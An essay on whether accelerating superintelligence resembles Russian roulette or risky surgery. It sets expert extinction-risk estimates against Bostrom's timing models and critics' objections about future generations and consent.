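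Neither remark includes a number, but several AI leaders have given odds that sound like those of Russian roulette. Millions of people first heard them in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly supported him, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hubinger's estimate with three others.

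| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "The risk", in Axios' summary |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |

These figures are similar in size to the 17% chance of death from one bullet in six chambers, but they measure different risks. Amodei's 25% presumably includes disasters that many people would survive, and Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, which is about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The comparison to Russian roulette may also lead people who have never thought about the odds of extinction to settle on roughly one in six.

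### What a revolver leaves out

People who accept the roulette comparison usually accept four claims along with it. They concern different things, so different arguments can answer them.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Why AI may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Players know the odds | Probability | Experts' estimates run from almost zero to near certainty |
| Refusing to play is safe | Probability | People would still die of disease and old age, and other dangers would remain |
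| No prize is worth the risk | Stakes | Success could bring cures and much longer lives |
| The people at risk never agreed to play | Rights | It doesn't differ, since most people have had no say |

A roulette player can work out the odds by counting the bullets and chambers. According to Axios, when people inside an AI company put the risk at 10%, they may mean that they are enormously uncertain about a technology without precedent. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18% will also say 10%. Waiting could help this person, because tests might show which figure is right and safety research might lower the risk. A roulette player gains nothing by waiting, so the comparison leaves out one of the best reasons for a pause.

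The Russian roulette comparison treats a pause as putting down the gun, which sets p_pause, q_pause and D to zero in the pause calculation. A pause then wins automatically, regardless of what the rival does or which medical advances are delayed. Few people who have thought about AI believe all three are zero, but the comparison makes it easy to forget these terms.

That calculation leaves out consent. A person may believe that a company has no right to impose a 5% risk of death on billions of strangers, however large the expected benefit. To that person, evidence that the risk is only 2% would make the wrong smaller but not remove it. In another comparison, from Axios, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, though those passengers could at least choose not to fly on it.

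### Paying to remove the last bullet

Roulette also draws attention to the possibility of removing the danger entirely, which people tend to overvalue. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, discuss a puzzle from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Suppose you are forced to play, but can first pay to remove one bullet. Would you pay more to go from one bullet to none, or from four to three? Most people feel they would pay much more to remove the last bullet, although either payment lowers the chance of death by the same 17 percentage points. This is an example of the certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to certain outcomes.

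A player who wants to survive and enjoy the remaining money should do the opposite. Steven Landsburg's *Another Rationality Test* (2011) explains why with a series of games. In the first, a six-chamber gun holds two bullets, and you decide how much you would pay to remove both. Your chance of death is one in three, the same as with one bullet in a three-chamber gun, so you should pay the same amount to remove that bullet.

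Suppose you have a 50% chance of being executed at once, and otherwise you play with the three-chamber gun. You should still offer the same amount, because you will have no use for the money if you are executed. But in this game your chance of death is 4 in 6 if you don't pay and 3 in 6 if you do, the same as if you had paid to go from four bullets to three.

Removing one of four bullets is therefore worth as much as removing both of two bullets, so it is worth more than removing the only bullet. If every dollar is worth the same to you, removing one of four bullets is worth up to a third of your money, but removing the only bullet is worth at most a sixth.

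*Zeckhauser's roulette* points out that the argument requires you to have no heirs and your remaining money to disappear when you die. This is a strange condition for a single player, but extinction would leave nobody with heirs. The same post suggests that regret explains the usual answer. A player who could have removed every bullet imagines dying because he was too cheap, while a player with four bullets could die whether or not he pays.

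A pause is usually more like going from four bullets to three. Someone who thinks a pause would cut the chance of takeover from 20% to 12% still faces a 12% chance afterwards. They will overrate the pause if they picture it as putting the gun down, and they may dismiss it if they notice only that some bullets remain. Landsburg's reasoning also suggests that pessimists should be willing to pay more than optimists for the same reduction in risk. Cutting the risk of extinction from 60% to 50% would be worth up to a fifth of a person's wealth, compared with a tenth for cutting it from 10% to zero.

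### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom has long been one of the best-known advocates of reducing human extinction risk, so many people were surprised when he argued against the roulette comparison. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation could kill them immediately, but if it succeeds, they will gain many years in better health.

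Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless something changes. An aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's title that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

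(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If the yearly risk stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

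| Life expectancy after success | Limit if life is as good as now | Limit if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 100 years | 60% | 80% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

By this standard, launching would be worthwhile even with five of the six chambers loaded. A one-in-six chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 233 years, far more than 40. But five times out of six, everyone would die at once. Bostrom has told critics that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading, because the model shows only when life expectancy rises and leaves out much else that matters.

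The simple model leaves out that people may value distant years less. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate of 3% a year. In the simple choice between now and never, that rate makes the 1,400 years count as about 33 and the 40 years as about 18, and the limit falls from 97% to 44%. He also notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, although the simple model treats this as a fair bet. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, for instance, the limit without discounting would be 83%. These limits are still high, but 97% is the most extreme of them.

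### How long the patient should wait

A patient can also postpone surgery until the surgeon improves. In Bostrom's next model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best moment to launch comes when another year of safety work would save no more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths would cost. At that point, the remaining risk is

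(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. The table shows the results for a starting risk of 50%, without discounting.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The recommended delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The starting risk doesn't appear in the formula for the risk level at which people should launch, so it affects only how long they should wait. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they should launch when the risk falls to 19%, which takes about 14 years from a starting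 risk of 80% and about 9 years from 50%. If the risk starts below 19%, they should launch at once.

Discounting alone makes the best delay longer, since the distant rewards of success count for less. Expecting a better life after success shortens the best delay, but once the future looks good enough, further improvement makes little difference and the main concern is living to see it.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the real system and use it to help with the research. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also run informative safety tests, they should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing,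 rather than fix a launch date in advance.

A person who prefers the surgery comparison can still support a pause. Bostrom's pause would come later than the one Christiano wants, though perhaps not much later if AI can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects. But Bostrom fears a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, push the work towards less careful developers, or become a permanent ban. He also warns that computer hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, making progress afterwards dangerously sudden. He concludes that his models alone don't support any particular policy.

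### Who is on the operating table

The surgery comparison has assumptions of its own. When a patient dies in surgery, other people live on, but if a superintelligence kills everyone, there will be no future generations. Bostrom's calculation gives this no weight because it counts only the interests of people alive today.

Suppose someone thinks that humanity's continued existence has value beyond the lives of people now living, and expects humanity to survive if nobody builds superintelligence. Let V be that value, measured in years of life per living person. The condition for launching becomes

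(1 − x) × (1,400 + V) > 40 + V

The limit is still 97% if V is 0, but it falls to 49% if V is 1,400 and to 12% if V is 10,000. None of these changes involves a new fact about AI. Bostrom knows this, since he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count and the delays make extinction less likely.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who names Bostrom as one of the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, criticises this choice in *Full speed ahead!*. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which Bostrom advances the bold claim that humanity should hurry and, when criticised, retreats to the modest claim that hurrying follows if only existing people count. Häggström also thinks that ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% as absurd. He may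 be right, but many would refuse because they didn't believe they could live that long, so their refusal wouldn't show how much they value a long life.

Readers who debated the paper with Bostrom online objected that existing people care about the future. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from haste, and that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if all possible future people matter equally. That is a reasonable description of most budgets. But as one reader answered, the model requires indifference to extinction, which is very different from caring less about future people.

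The calculation also depends on success bringing very long lives, and on there being no other way to get them. Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence. One reader thought the main analysis should include this possibility and give it a probability.

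Another pointed out that the worst outcome in the model is death, whereas powerful AI might let a few people hold everyone else in permanent servitude. The model also leaves out AI takeovers that people survive, because x is the chance of extinction. Bostrom notes that people might survive a takeover and live well, which would make the tolerable risk of takeover higher than 97%. The tolerable risk would be lower than 97% if survivors might instead wish they had died.

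### Who signs the consent form

A heart patient decides whether to have their own operation, but the gamble on superintelligence involves many people whose interests conflict, as Bostrom himself shows. In his model, the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Suppose success would give everyone 20 extra years. Someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left should refuse anything above 25%. At a 40% risk, the operation would be in the first person's interests but against the second's.

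Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds superintelligence. In the online debate, Bostrom answered that analysing the trade-offs can help people choose without settling who should make the choice. That is true of his equations, but the comparison with surgery suggests that the people at risk should choose, because patients normally agree to their operations. Consent also matters for a ban, which would bind dying people who would rather take the risk. The vote Häggström wants would give them a say, but they could be outvoted.

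One reader used the model to construct a different bargain. In a footnote, Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. That gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than 40, so the bargain is worth taking under the model. The reader expected almost everyone to find it horrifying. He also argued that the original gamble is worse than this bargain for anyone who cares even a little about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

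Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are equal. The bargain would also leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. Both are good reasons not to treat the cases alike, but life expectancy can't capture either of them. The distinction between killing and allowing deaths might also count against a launch. If a company's AI system killed everyone, the company would have caused those deaths, while people who wait for safer systems don't cause anyone to age.

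Bostrom openly set aside future generations and much else, including the moral status of digital minds and how countries would share the benefits. He told his critics that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall. Philosophers often work out a view without endorsing it, and he thinks this one is worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view.

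His critics have a better case against the surgery comparison than against the equations. The paper states the assumptions behind its models, but it also calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding "if only people now alive count". Readers can easily remember the analogy and forget that it depends on this condition, much as readers of a takeover story remember the plot and forget that it was presented as an illustration.

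### The same credence, opposite conclusions

Suppose three people agree that launching superintelligence now would carry a 20% chance of extinction, that success would give everyone 1,400 years of life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence.

| What the person cares about | Highest risk they would accept | View at 20% | View at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lifespans of people now alive | 97% | Surgery | Surgery |
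| Also humanity's future, worth 10,000 years per living person | 12% | Roulette | Roulette |
| Approval by a majority of the world, before anything else | None without a vote | Roulette | Roulette |

A new risk estimate affects someone's choice between launching now and never launching only if it crosses their limit. A report that raises the estimated risk from 20% to 60% should worry all three people but change none of their choices. One that lowers it to 10% would change only the choice of the person whose limit is 12%. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year and counts only living people has a limit of 44%, so a rise to 60% should change their mind. People who quote new estimates seldom ask what their listeners' limits are.

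The real disputes vary in the same way. Häggström says Bostrom hasn't backed away from his earlier view that premature superintelligence could plausibly cause extinction, and that the chance is substantial. Quoting Hinton's 20% to Bostrom wouldn't address his disagreement with Häggström, which is about what gamble is acceptable and who may take it. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Their estimate is above even the 97% limit, so lowering it could matter a great deal, and so could raising Bostrom's.

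A person's estimate of the risk also matters more when the question is how long to pause. In Bostrom's model, if safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, a starting risk of 20% justifies a delay of about eight months, while a starting risk of 50% justifies more than nine years. Someone who firmly prefers the surgery comparison could therefore come to support a long pause by raising their estimate, without seeing AI development as roulette.

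Before arguing about the estimates, it helps to ask each side what level of risk would change their mind. If someone who compares the gamble to surgery would reject it at 30%, evidence about the risk is worth discussing. If someone who compares it to roulette would refuse even at 1%, they may be thinking of future generations or of consent, and a lower estimate won't address either concern.
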